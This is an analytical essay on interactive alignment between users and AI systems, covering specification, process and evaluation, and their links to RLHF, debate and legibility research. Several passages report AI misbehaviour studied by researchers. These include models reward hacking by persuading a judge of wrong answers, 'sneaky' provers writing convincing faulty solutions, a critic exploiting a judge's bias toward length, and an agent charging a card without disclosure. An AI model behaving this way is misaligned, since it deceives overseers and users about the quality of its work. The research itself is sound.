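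Mathematicians had already raised the problem of understanding after the 6 October release. OpenAI had consulted an advisory group on AI and mathematics at the Institute for Advanced Study, and in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) it promised to improve the explanations and presentation of future papers. The group had suggested formal proofs for work that people don't understand, according to *Математичні рішення OpenAI не відповідають галузевим стандартам* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechCrunch report. Most of the manuscripts had no formal proof, and only 10 of the 719 came with an account of how the model had reached its result. The Association for Human Mathematics responded by calling for "a vision of science that centers human understanding", as quoted by Zhu and colleagues. They also cite a warning from winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in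 mathematics, that using open problems to test AI can put producing solutions ahead of understanding them.

Mathematicians relied on results that no single person fully understands long before AI. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to tens of thousands of pages, and Quanta Magazine reports that no human had fully understood it. In November 2026 the startup Axiom Math announced a formal version and said it had found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process. Mathematicians now have much better evidence that the theorem is true, but the formal version hasn't improved any one person's understanding of it.

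### How can an interface support comprehension?

Whether understanding the output matters to a user depends on what they want to do next. Zhu and colleagues cite a programmer's account of building software with AI. The programmer argues that understanding a program gives people ideas for what to build next, even when they no longer need to check the code.

Terry and colleagues suggest tailoring help to the user, so that a novice programmer gets more explanation than an expert. Whether this help has worked is hard to tell because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, people can give a correct answer, feel confident, or find an explanation clear without understanding the subject. In a study by Kim and colleagues, participants thought Theta's explanations justified its answers almost equally well whether the answers were right or wrong.

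A better test is to ask the user to do something new with the output. A programmer who understands the to-do app should be able to predict what happens if someone finishes a weekly task two days late, or find the code to change to make tasks repeat every two weeks. A mathematician could try to adapt the proof to a related problem.

Such exercises take time, and many people use AI to save time. Studies cited by Zhu and colleagues suggest that the form of help affects how much people learn. In one study, people did worse on their own after unrestricted use of an AI assistant. In another, students learned more with a structured AI tutor. An interface for comprehension may therefore need to leave some of the work to the user, while an interface for verification should remove as much work as possible. Users should be able to choose between the two, since the same person may want to understand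 one program and just use another.

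## Are specification, process and evaluation three separate problems?

Specification, process and evaluation are separate problems in the sense that each can go wrong while the other two go well. But in practice users often work on all three at once, and where specification ends and process begins depends on the user's goal. Researchers have also described difficulties that this division covers poorly or not at all.

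### Can each one fail alone?

One feature can help with all three problems. Terry and colleagues cite the editable steps in Liu and colleagues' spreadsheet tool. These steps show how the system interpreted the request, determine the code it writes next, and help the user understand the result.

The three also overlap in time. A user may settle on a goal or a method only after seeing some output. For instance, a coding assistant might offer a fast model and a slower, more capable one, and the user may not know whether the slower one is worth the wait until they see what the fast one produces. Terry and colleagues' process gulf belongs mainly to Norman's gulf of execution but extends into his gulf of evaluation, because seeing how a system reached an output can help the user judge it.

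This overlap doesn't make the three problems the same. Terry and colleagues define them as objectives, and one feature can serve several objectives. A better test is whether the system can meet two of the objectives and miss the third. Variations on the flight booking in *SPEAR* show that it can:

| What the agent does | Does it understand the request? | Is its method acceptable? | Can the traveller judge the result? |
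|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the closest airport when "convenient" meant the earliest arrival, but pays correctly and reports the details | No | Yes | Yes |
| Books the right flight, charges a personal card without asking, and says so | Yes | No | Yes |
| Books the right flight with the company account, but reports only "confirmed" | Yes | Yes | No |

Each failure needs a different remedy. The specification failure needs a question about what "convenient" means, the process failure needs a rule about payment, and the evaluation failure needs a fuller message. In Long and Chilton's original example, the agent charges the personal card and doesn't mention it, so process and evaluation both fail. A fuller message would reveal the charge but would not make it acceptable.

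### Is a requirement about what or how?

Many requirements could count as either specification (what the system produces) or process (how it produces it). Terry and colleagues illustrate specification with a to-do app "written in JavaScript and HTML", and process with an assistant that describes the libraries and coding style it will use. But the language, the libraries and the style are all visible in the finished code. Someone who has to maintain the app may see all three as part of the product, even if someone who only wants to tick off tasks may not care about any of them.

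The line moves because people have goals within goals. For someone who wants to attend a conference, flying is one way to get there. Once they decide to fly, flying becomes the goal and choosing an airport becomes part of how to do it.

One way to tell whether a requirement is about process is to ask whether one of two identical outputs could meet it while the other did not. "Run this on my computer, not in the cloud" is clearly a process requirement by this test, because the finished app would look the same either way.

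The requirement "use no unlicensed code" is harder to classify. Copyright law treats copied code differently from identical code written independently, so on that reading the requirement is about process. But "include no code that matches a public project" describes the program itself, so it is part of the specification. Copilot's filter blocks suggestions that match public code, so by this test it enforces a specification, although Terry and colleagues count it as control over the process.

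The distinction determines what evidence the user needs. Anyone with the finished code can search it for matches, but to find out whether the system copied something, they may also need a record of how it produced the code.

### Goals that change along the way

Long and Chilton point out that users may not know exactly what they want until they see what the system produces. Shankar and colleagues saw this in people who changed their criteria while grading outputs. In such cases, evaluating one result helps the user specify the next.

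People also revise their goals before there is any output. Subramonyam and colleagues describe someone writing an encyclopedia article about chocolate who plans a very long section heading on the effects of cacao farming. The writer pictures how it would look on the page and shortens it to "Ethical impacts of Cacao farming". This works because the writer knows what a word processor will do with the heading. A language model's output is much harder to picture in advance, so users have to do more of this revision after the model responds.

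An observer often can't tell which alignment problem has occurred. If a user rejects a poster, the system may have misread the request, or the user may have changed their mind. Restating the request first could have prevented a misreading, but it would not have helped with a change of mind, because the user would have approved the restatement. Researchers who measure specification alignment by how often users accept the first result will count both cases as misreadings.

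### From "evaluation support" to "evaluation alignment"

The 2023 version of Terry and colleagues' paper calls the third part "evaluation support" and says that this part does not align the AI. The 2024 version calls it "evaluation alignment".

The new name has some justification. Terry and colleagues want systems to adapt their help to the person checking the output, which is a way of adjusting to the user. The name also presents checking as a necessary part of a successful interaction, whereas designers could easily treat "support" as optional.

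However, "alignment" now has two meanings. In specification and process, it means that the user and the system agree. In evaluation, it means that the user can tell whether the result is right. In one of Long and Chilton's examples, the agent tells the traveller that the flight costs $350 and lands 30 minutes after the deadline. The traveller can easily tell that this booking is wrong, so it meets the evaluation meaning of alignment. Someone who reads that a product has "high evaluation alignment" might conclude that its results are usually right.

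Other researchers have begun to use the terms differently. Long and Chilton define evaluation as how people and agents "agree on what counts as success", which Terry and colleagues would treat largely as specification. Long and Chilton also define process more narrowly than Terry and colleagues do, as how an agent decides when to act, ask, defer or pause.

The 2024 version also drops some useful subdivisions, including the split between means alignment and control alignment. The new definition is about control and influence, although some of its examples concern means, such as which collections of code a model may use. A designer who follows the definition could give users many controls but no acceptable method to choose.

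The 2023 version also separated what the user wants from the *constraints and desiderata* on it. Without that category, it is less clear that a condition like "use no unlicensed code" can be part of the specification.

### What builds up over repeated use

Long and Chilton's two additions, adaptation and recalibration, concern problems that appear only over repeated use.

Suppose the company account has expired and the traveller tells the agent to use their personal card this once, planning to claim the money back. This is reasonable, but if the agent suggests the same card for the next trip and the traveller accepts because it is convenient, the workaround can become routine, with the traveller regularly lending money to their employer. Every booking would get three yeses in the table above, so checking the bookings one at a time would not reveal the problem. Long and Chilton suggest that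 the agent should mention when the company account is working again and offer to switch back.

Recalibration departs less from the original scheme. A traveller who wrongly believes that the agent has saved a preference misunderstands what it can do, and Terry and colleagues already include that in specification alignment. Long and Chilton add that good results can cause such misunderstandings. After several successful trips, the traveller might let the agent book any flight under $400 without asking, although its past success doesn't show that it can handle an unusual trip.

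### Before the request, and at the wrong level of detail

The gulf of envisioning comes before the user makes a request. Subramonyam and colleagues divide the user's uncertainty at this stage into a *capability gap* (what the model can do), an *instruction gap* (how to ask for it) and an *intentionality gap* (what to expect back).

For example, "Write a toast for Taylor" leaves out that Taylor is a close friend who is retiring, and that the toast should be funny, last about five minutes and mention golf. The system could ask about some of this, or write a draft for the user to correct. Subramonyam and colleagues warn that people fixate on the first examples they see, which makes it harder to explore alternatives. After a series of small corrections, the user may therefore have a polished toast that still isn't what they wanted.

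The capability and instruction gaps fit under specification. The intentionality gap also affects evaluation, because someone with no idea what to expect has little to compare the result with.

*Making Abstraction Concrete* (Min, Hollan and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem differently. It surveys 457 papers on interactive systems and proposes a *gulf of abstraction*, the distance between how a user thinks about a task and how the system represents it. This gulf covers both forming an intention and judging a result, so it includes parts of both specification and evaluation.

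The system can miss the user's level in either direction:

- In an *undershoot*, it works at a lower level than the user needs. A Photoshop expert has to build similar objects out of single brush strokes, or a reader has to find the main points in pages of generated text.
- In an *overshoot*, it works at a higher level than the user needs. A summary is so short that the reader has to go back to the documents, or voice commands are too coarse for a precise change.

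The gulf of abstraction helps designers decide whether to give users more or less detail. If users can't evaluate a long program, the three-part division shows that they need help, and calling the problem an undershoot suggests giving them a summary. But the gulf of abstraction can't replace process alignment, because whether an agent may charge a personal card has nothing to do with the level of detail.

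Min and colleagues add that a language model may answer similar prompts at different levels of detail. This makes it harder to learn what to expect from a model than from the text editor vi, where "dw" always deletes a word.

### When the same words mean different things

In Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2025), in *Alignment Games*, someone asks an AI to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The requester imagines bold shapes and little text, but the AI produces bright colors and cartoons. Both readings fit the words. The paper calls this *conceptual misalignment* and lists seven kinds of difference that can cause it. Here is how four of them might apply to the poster:

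| Kind of difference | The requester's idea | The AI's interpretation | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features matter | The amount of text matters | Only color, lettering and pictures matter | "Pay attention to the amount of text too" |
| What a feature should be like | Simple, bold pictures | Cartoons | Show a poster with the right kind of pictures |
| Which goal comes first | Readability | Novelty | "Put readability before novelty" |
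| What sort of thing it is | A children's museum poster | A birthday invitation | "Think of a museum, not a party" |

A user who sees only the finished poster might ask the AI to "make it less childish". The AI could then mute the colors, which were fine, and keep the cartoons. If the interface listed the features and priorities behind the design, the user could correct the one that caused the problem. The user can also prompt a repair indirectly. If the user says that children will see the poster from across a hallway, the AI may infer that the text should be larger.

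Subramonyam and colleagues present this as a complement to specification, process and evaluation alignment. Most of it describes specification in more detail, although users often discover the difference while evaluating. They developed it through more than 200 hours of discussion and applied it to problems from earlier studies. They have not tested whether their repairs work, or whether these misunderstandings caused those problems. The list of features would also be a working description of the AI's interpretation, and might not match what happens inside the model.

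### Knowing that something is wrong, but not what to ask for

Users can also get stuck between evaluating one result and specifying the next. *Repair as Representational Work* (Sato, 2026) analyzed 18 published accounts of people trying to correct an AI's work, 13 of them about building software. In one account, a person with a background in graphic design and no coding knowledge had friends review an AI-written app. One friend suggested descriptive class names, and the AI tool made the change when the designer passed on the suggestion. The same friend commented on the app's inline styling, but the designer couldn't tell whether the fault was in the code or in how they had uploaded it, and never acted on the comment. The designer could use the naming suggestion as an instruction, but someone had to diagnose the styling problem before anyone could write an instruction to fix it.

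Experienced developers can also struggle to describe a fault usefully. In one development manager's log, nine consecutive messages were about a selection that kept disappearing from a list. Seven were brief complaints that the bug was still there, one described when it happened, and the last reported that it was fixed. The fix came three turns after the message describing when the bug happened, but Sato doesn't credit that message with the fix.

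Terry and colleagues say that users assess an output partly to decide what to do next. But the two kinds of help they describe, verification and comprehension, don't fully cover that decision. The designer knew there was a problem and didn't need to understand the whole program, but needed help turning the friend's comment into a request. The AI tool could perhaps have helped by asking a few questions about what the friend had seen.

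### When several people share one AI

A group adds disagreements among its members. One user has to reach an understanding with one AI system. With five users, each has to do this, and there are also ten pairs of users who could disagree with each other.

Terry and colleagues describe two ways for a team to write a specification. One person can summarize the group's wishes for the AI, or everyone can work with the AI at the same time while it helps them reach a consensus. A single summary is simpler, but the person writing it may accidentally hide a disagreement. The AI could also explain the result to each member in a form that suits their expertise, since a programmer and an illustrator would check different things.

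Even perfect communication may not produce an agreed goal. Suppose three colleagues rank three poster designs:

- Ana prefers the museum style, then cartoons, then photographs.
- Ben prefers cartoons, then photographs, then the museum style.
- Chloe prefers photographs, then the museum style, then cartoons.

Two of the three prefer the museum style to cartoons, two prefer cartoons to photographs, and two prefer photographs to the museum style. Whichever design the AI makes, a majority would prefer another. This is Condorcet's eighteenth-century voting paradox. Even if the AI understands all three people perfectly, it still can't tell which design to make, so the group also needs a rule for deciding or a person with authority to choose.

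Terry and colleagues distinguish this from *pluralistic alignment*, which tries to build a model that considers the moral values of different people and cultures. They expect such a model to make interfaces for groups easier to design, but the group would still have to choose a poster.

### Does the division predict anything?

Terry and colleagues say their scheme, like Norman's gulfs, helps people describe, evaluate and improve designs. They don't claim it predicts how users will behave. They also don't report whether two designers would sort the same features the same way, and the examples of programming languages and libraries suggest they might not.

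Sato's cases come closer to testing a prediction. If skill with AI tools were a single ability, people who are good at telling an AI what they want should also be good at understanding what it returns. One user kept exact records of prompts across four tools but understood very little of the code the tools produced. The graphic designer used visual training to adjust the interface but couldn't read the code behind it. Sato argues that Norman's two gulfs predict such mismatches, whereas on a single scale of expertise they would be noise.

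This evidence is weak because the cases are people's own accounts of past projects, and Sato connected them to Norman's gulfs after reading them. Only two cases clearly show a user receiving useful information and being unable to act on it. They also support a division into two problems, telling the system what to do and understanding what comes back, but don't show that process is a third.

Sato claims that fixing AI-written software requires an ability to read the results, and that users don't pick up this ability along the way. Six people started with little or none of it, and none reported gaining it during the project. Sato says that a collection of cases in which users routinely learned the ability, or managed without it, would count against the claim. Terry and colleagues give no such test for their three-part division.

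An experiment could test whether the division into specification, process and evaluation reflects how people go wrong. Researchers could give people tasks in which the AI misreads the request, uses an unacceptable method, or returns a result that is hard to check. Some participants would see a restatement of the request, some could follow and change the AI's steps, and some would get help checking the result. If the division is right, each kind of help should work best on the matching failure. If one kind worked best on all three, designers could still use the division as a checklist, but it would be a poor guide to which tool to build.

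## How does interactive alignment relate to alignment research on models?

Alignment research on models addresses versions of the same three problems. Developers have to convey what they want from a model, influence how it works, and check what it produces. They do this mostly during training, using judgments from paid raters or other models. Training changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds to everyone. In interactive alignment, the user makes the judgments, which usually affect only the current task.

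| Problem | During training | During use |
|---|---|---|
| Conveying the goal | Raters compare answers to sample requests | The user answers questions, gives examples or corrects a draft |
| Influencing the process | Graders mark reasoning steps, and researchers study the model's internal workings | The user edits a plan, a method or a permission |
| Checking the result | Critics help a judge decide which answers to reward | Tests, sources and critics help the user decide whether to accept an answer |

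Terry and colleagues argue that designers can narrow a gulf by improving the model, for example through instruction tuning, or by improving the interaction.

### Instruction tuning and reward models

Early language models could continue a text but were poor at following instructions. Given "Write a TODO app", such a model might have continued with a second exercise for programming students. Instruction tuning trains a model to carry out requests, using example requests paired with good responses. This narrowed the specification gulf for every user without changing the interface.

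Developers then refine the model with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Raters compare answers to the same request, and a separate *reward model* learns to predict their choices. The main model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that ChatGPT was based on, raters ranked four to nine answers to each request, according to *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons (9 × 8 / 2).

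A common kind of reward model gives each answer a score *r* and predicts how often raters will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

Suppose 70% of raters prefer a to-do app that hides finished tasks, and 30% prefer one that crosses them out. The reward model can represent this split by scoring the first app about 0.85 higher. But the main model is trained to maximize this score, so with enough training it will produce the app that hides finished tasks nearly every time. That is a sensible default, but it will be wrong for three users in ten. Asking the user which they prefer would avoid this, but each new user would have to answer the same question.

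Training suits wishes that nearly everyone shares, such as getting a program when they ask for one, while interaction suits wishes that differ between people or depend on facts the model doesn't have. Interaction also depends on training, since models seldom ask useful questions unless developers have trained them to, as Trinh and colleagues did.

Raters have some advantages over users. They can compare several answers side by side, and developers can combine many raters' judgments. But raters usually didn't make the request themselves. They can tell whether a to-do app works, but they can only guess whether it suits the person who asked for it.

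### Marking steps and studying the model's internal workings

A developer can reward a model for its final answers alone or use *process supervision*, in which graders mark each step of its reasoning. Terry and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hunter Lightman and colleagues in which marking the steps led to better answers.

A faulty solution in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows what grading the steps adds. Two flatmates have 1,150 square feet to paint. A gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50, and they split the bill. The solution adds up the area correctly but gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25, rounds up to four gallons and charges each person $100. The correct quotient is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each person owes $75. A grader who sees only the answer can mark it wrong, but this gives the model no signal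 about where the error occurred. Grading each step makes it possible to reward the addition and penalise the division.

The same marks would show a user which line to correct. Terry and colleagues suggest that products could show users the more reliable reasoning this training produces. However, the leading companies show only summaries of their models' reasoning, and even the full text may leave out what influenced the answer.

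Mathematics graders check only whether a step is correct, but a user may also need to know whether it is acceptable, as with the charge to the traveller's personal card.

Interpretability research also aims to show how a model works, but researchers usually want an explanation that holds across many inputs, while a user needs only enough to change one result. Chen and colleagues' dashboard combines the two by giving users a research tool, the probe.

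### Debate with human judges

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods of supervising AI on tasks whose results people can't easily judge unaided. It is similar to evaluation alignment, since both require someone to judge work they might not have been able to do. But a rater's mistake can spread further than a user's, because training can teach the model to repeat whatever misled the rater.

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides which is right, in the hope that lies are easier to refute than to defend. The verdict serves as the reward in training, and a user of a product could also read the debate before deciding what to believe. The same year, Jan Leike and colleagues proposed *recursive reward modelling*, which trains helper models to evaluate parts of a task that is too large for a person. For example, someone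 judging an AI-written novel could read summaries of what happens to each character. Developers also train the helpers on human judgments, so each generation of helpers can assist in training a more capable one.

Terry and colleagues expect both methods to produce AI whose output is easier for users to evaluate. Results for debate with human judges have been mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which short debates failed to help people answer reading questions. Debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not.

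Carro and colleagues ran their own experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological topics. They recruited people so that about half began with a false general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. Each person then chose between two more specific statements, for instance that US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for these aircraft or that it only supported early research. Some people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Others questioned a single adviser assigned to argue for either the true or the false statement.

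Among people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase. Among those with an adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Because the groups started ten percentage points apart, comparing their changes makes debate's advantage look larger than the nine-point gap at the end. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19. Debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9%, and a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

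Both studies show that debate can correct false beliefs, but not that users should rely on it. The 57.6% result in Carro and colleagues' experiments is only a little better than tossing a coin. Five commercial models that were to serve as judges answered the same kind of question correctly 85% to 93% of the time before reading any debate. A user who copied one of them would have done far better than the people who judged debates. Debate is meant for situations in which nobody can assume that the AI is honest or correct. An ordinary user with a usually reliable chatbot instead needs to notice the occasional wrong answer without rejecting many right ones.

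Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested something closer to this. They told people that the AI was right most of the time but not always. In their first study, 192 people discussed difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of them. Half first read its arguments for both possible answers. These arguments helped when GPT-4 was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In the second study, people checked GPT-4's long answers by searching online, and some also had its guidance on how to do the research. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones.

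Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment, in which people talking to a model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who had longer conversations were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This strategy works as long as people know things the model doesn't, so its benefit shrinks as models improve.

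A developer can get better judgments by paying several raters to vote on each answer, whereas someone asking a chatbot about a contract usually has to judge the answer alone. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers after a debate, giving more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having the judges discuss the question didn't help.

### Debate with AI judges

Human judgments are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use a model as the judge. Carro and colleagues found that this removes much of debate's benefit. Reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the other models that were not given a prior belief showed no significant change.

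Debate can still be useful in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. In the ordinary version, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the answer was right, and the share of yes votes became the reward. In the debate version, the model also acted as a critic, attacking the solution before the vote. Six yes votes out of eight gave the solver a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

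Without a critic, the model learned to persuade the judge of wrong answers, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, a problem known as *reward hacking*. With a critic, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones held roughly steady for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained with the correct answers. This gain in peak accuracy is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

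The critic also needed a word limit. In early runs without one, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but sometimes left the critic too little room to explain a real flaw. Designers who put an AI critic in a product should test whether people also favour longer criticisms.

Kenton and colleagues used no human judges and didn't test whether their model's solutions became easier for people to check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) likewise studies debate mainly as a way of assigning rewards, which it distinguishes from helping people. Success in training therefore doesn't yet support Terry and colleagues' expectation that debate will make output easier for users to evaluate.

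### Training models to write solutions that people can check

Kirchner and colleagues tested that kind of benefit directly. They first trained a model to solve school arithmetic problems, rewarding only correct answers. The model became very accurate, but began solving each problem in several ways, and later its solutions became largely unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution got worse at telling which were right.

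The researchers then made checkability part of the reward. Their method repeats these steps:

1. Train a small model, the *verifier*, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. Train a large model in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns them for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
3. Add both kinds of solution to the verifier's training data and start again with a newly trained verifier.

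The sneaky role keeps the verifier from trusting anything just because it looks neat. The faulty paint calculation came from a late round of this training, when each wrong solution was mostly correct.

In the main study, 75 contractors made nearly 16,000 judgments. Over successive rounds they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these solutions were about as easy to check as the original model's, and the trained model solved many more problems than the original did. But it solved fewer than the model trained only to be correct, a loss the paper calls a *legibility tax*.

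The study shows that a small model can stand in for people when developers want solutions that people can check. But the verifier has to be the right size. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the large model's computing power, and a verifier as large as that model didn't become harder to fool. The method also needs problems with known answers, and Kirchner and colleagues tested it on only one set of arithmetic problems.

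Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve a problem and another could rewrite the solution. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) does this by training a "translator" to turn a finished solution into a form that is easier to check. It reports better legibility with no loss of accuracy, but leaves tests with people to future work.

The translator resembles a surrogate process, except that it has to preserve the original argument, including its mistakes. If it quietly corrected 3.25 to 2.875, the user would be checking a solution that the first model never wrote.

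### Better interfaces for raters

Interface design can also improve the model. Raters need help with evaluation as much as users do, and a model trained on their ratings learns their mistakes. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* divides the design of a rating interface into four stages: choosing which outputs to show, presenting them in a form people can understand, letting raters explore them, and recording their feedback. Standard interfaces do little at the middle two stages, since they put two answers side by side and have raters pick the better one.

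*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) redesigns this comparison for long answers. It uses GPT-4 to split each answer into claims that each contain one piece of information. For example, a sentence about an actor who has also written and directed two short films becomes separate claims about acting, writing and directing. DxHF fades the claims less relevant to the question and draws lines between similar claims in the two answers. Raters can still read the original text.

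Shi and colleagues had 160 people each compare five pairs of answers with DxHF and five with an ordinary interface. Accuracy was 66.3% with DxHF and 61.6% without it, and comparisons with DxHF took 18 seconds longer on average. The accuracy gain rose to 6.4 percentage points when the researchers left out people who were completely sure of their choices.

If three raters used the ordinary interface and made independent mistakes, their majority choice would be right about 67% of the time. One rater using DxHF would therefore be nearly as accurate as the three combined. In practice, raters tend to make mistakes on the same difficult pairs, so the extra raters would probably help less.

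"Accuracy" here means agreement with the preferences recorded in an existing data set. This is a reasonable target for training data, but a user may have good reasons to disagree with the majority. Shi and colleagues also excluded questions that required specialist knowledge, so the study doesn't show whether splitting up answers helps people judge work beyond their expertise. One participant warned that reading separate claims could make people miss the overall impression, and the researchers agree that DxHF is better suited to judging facts than tone or coherence.

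A follow-up with 36 people tested which features helped. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full tool, 65.7% without the links and 63% without the fading. With only three comparisons per person for each version, these differences are too small to show much.

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that lets people compare groups of behaviours instead of pairs. The interface sorts short videos of a simulated robot into clusters on a circular chart. The rater picks two groups, removes any videos that don't belong, and chooses the better group. If one group has five videos and the other has three, the system records five preferences from that choice.

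Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning used this interface and a pairwise one for 21 minutes each to teach a one-legged robot to move. They gave 86.7% more preferences with groups than with pairs, and 10.8% of the group preferences were mistakes, compared with 12.8% of the pairwise ones. Robots trained on the group preferences scored 60.9% higher on average, but with so few participants the difference was not statistically significant.

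The paper's headline improvement of 69% comes from simulated raters, for whom the difference was significant. These raters chose which groups to compare using the robot's true scores, which a real person would have to estimate by watching. When every method was limited to the same number of preferences, the interactive method's lead over comparing pairs was no longer significant, so much of its benefit may come from collecting more data. Participants also found the interactive method more demanding, and Kompatscher and colleagues doubt that their chart would work for the far larger range of text a language model can write.

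The researchers also used the interface to teach one robot to do the splits and another to do a double backflip, the latter from 1,032 preferences in 34 minutes. The person giving feedback was also the one who wanted the behavior, and their choices changed the robot's weights, so they had both a user's judgment and a developer's power to change the model.

A chatbot user's choice can also serve both interactive alignment and model training. Shi and colleagues show a ChatGPT screen where an ordinary user chooses the better of two answers. The user may pick the one that suits the task at hand, perhaps a shorter answer because they are in a hurry. If a developer trains on that choice, it becomes evidence about what other people want too, so the interface should record why the user made it.

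## Can a good interface make up for a misaligned or opaque model?

A good interface can make up for some of a model's faults. It can prompt the model to ask questions it would otherwise seldom ask, and it can run a program that the model only claims to have tested. It helps much less when everything the user knows about the work comes from the model.

A model is misaligned if it behaves in ways its user or developer doesn't want, which includes giving a false account of its own work. It is opaque if people can't follow how it works. A model can have either fault without the other.

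### The same model in two clinics

The most direct case for the interface is in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues describe the behavior of an AI product as a function of three things:

B = f(M, S, C)

Here *M* is the model's weights and *S* is the scaffold, meaning everything around them, such as prompts, memory, tools and the interface. *C* is the context, which covers who uses the product, for what, and under whose supervision.

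Two hypothetical clinical systems have identical weights, and a user asks each about a drug interaction. System A passes the question to the model and returns its first answer. System B makes the model ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies, and gives no recommendation until it has them. Testing the model alone would give the same results for both systems.

In one illustration, a person taking lisinopril for blood pressure asks a chatbot whether a potassium supplement is safe. Lisinopril makes the kidneys remove less potassium, so a supplement can raise blood potassium to a dangerous level. The chatbot advises caution by default. When instructed to clarify first, it asks about the dose, kidney disease and recent blood tests, then advises the person not to start the supplement before a doctor has checked their potassium.

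This argument shows that a model's test score can't settle how a product will behave. One model that behaves differently in two scaffolds is enough to prove this. The claim that a good scaffold can make up for any model's flaws is much stronger, because it requires a suitable scaffold for every model. For example, System B is no safer than System A if the model asks about allergies and then ignores the answer.

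Vishwarupe and colleagues also write that evidence about a model gives "only an upper bound" for claims about a deployed product. Taken literally, this means no product can behave better than tests of its model suggest. But in their own clinical example, System B does better than the model alone.

### What benchmarks leave out

To compare scaffolds, developers would need tests of what a scaffold does for the user. Vishwarupe and colleagues looked for such tests in 16 well-known benchmarks. Two outside coders rated each benchmark on eight qualities, from 0 (absent) to 2 (explicitly measured), and agreed on 120 of the 128 ratings. Three of the qualities came from Terry and colleagues' scheme.

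None of the 16 benchmarks measures whether a system helps its user check the output. Only τ-bench, which tests tool-using agents that must follow a company's policies, got any credit for user control over the process, and it got a 1 because that control is indirect. Specification did better, with a 2 for Rifts, the set of opening messages that sometimes call for a question.

The zero for verification partly reflects strict scoring. One coder gave a 1 to HELM, a broad set of language-model tests, for its measures of explanation, but the rule for borderline cases reduced it to 0. The criteria also came from research on interaction, so benchmarks with other purposes were bound to score badly. Kim and colleagues' experiment with Theta did measure whether people could catch wrong answers, but developers can't easily repeat a study of that size for every new model.

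### One prompt, three models

Vishwarupe and colleagues then tested three models on 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four conditions, producing 180 transcripts. In one condition, the model got no added instructions. In the others, it was told to clarify the request first, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to state its confidence and assumptions and suggest ways to check the answer. Coders scored the transcripts without knowing which instructions the model had received. The table shows the average score for verification support, on a scale from 0 to 2, for the 12 questions that left out something important.

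| Model | Nothing added | Clarify first | Plan and confirm | Support verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The verification instructions gave Claude the top score on all 12 questions and made no difference to GPT-4o, a much older model. Llama 4 Scout did best with no added instructions, though the differences among its scores were not statistically significant. Instructions to propose a plan had similarly uneven effects, raising Claude's score for user control from 0 to 1.50 and GPT-4o's from 0.33 to 0.42, while none of Llama's transcripts gave the user any control.

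An interface that relies on instructing the model works only if the model follows the instructions. Claude's perfect score shows only that Claude complied, because the instructions told it to write what the coders were looking for. Nobody tested whether its stated confidence was accurate or whether readers caught more mistakes. Extra text about an answer can also do harm, since the explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment made people more confident in wrong answers.

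GPT-4o's result is only weak evidence against interfaces in general, because instructions are just one part of a scaffold. An interface that ran GPT-4o's code or looked up its sources would give the user evidence whether or not the model followed its instructions.

### Safety measures outside the model

Another reason to look beyond the model is that it often lacks the information it would need to act safely, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property*. A phishing email may be an ordinary message asking someone to open a link to a malicious web page, which the model writing the email never sees. The model can't tell whether the request comes from a criminal or a marketing department, and if it refused everyone, it would be useless for writing email. Email scanners and lists of known malicious addresses can catch phishing that the model can't recognize.

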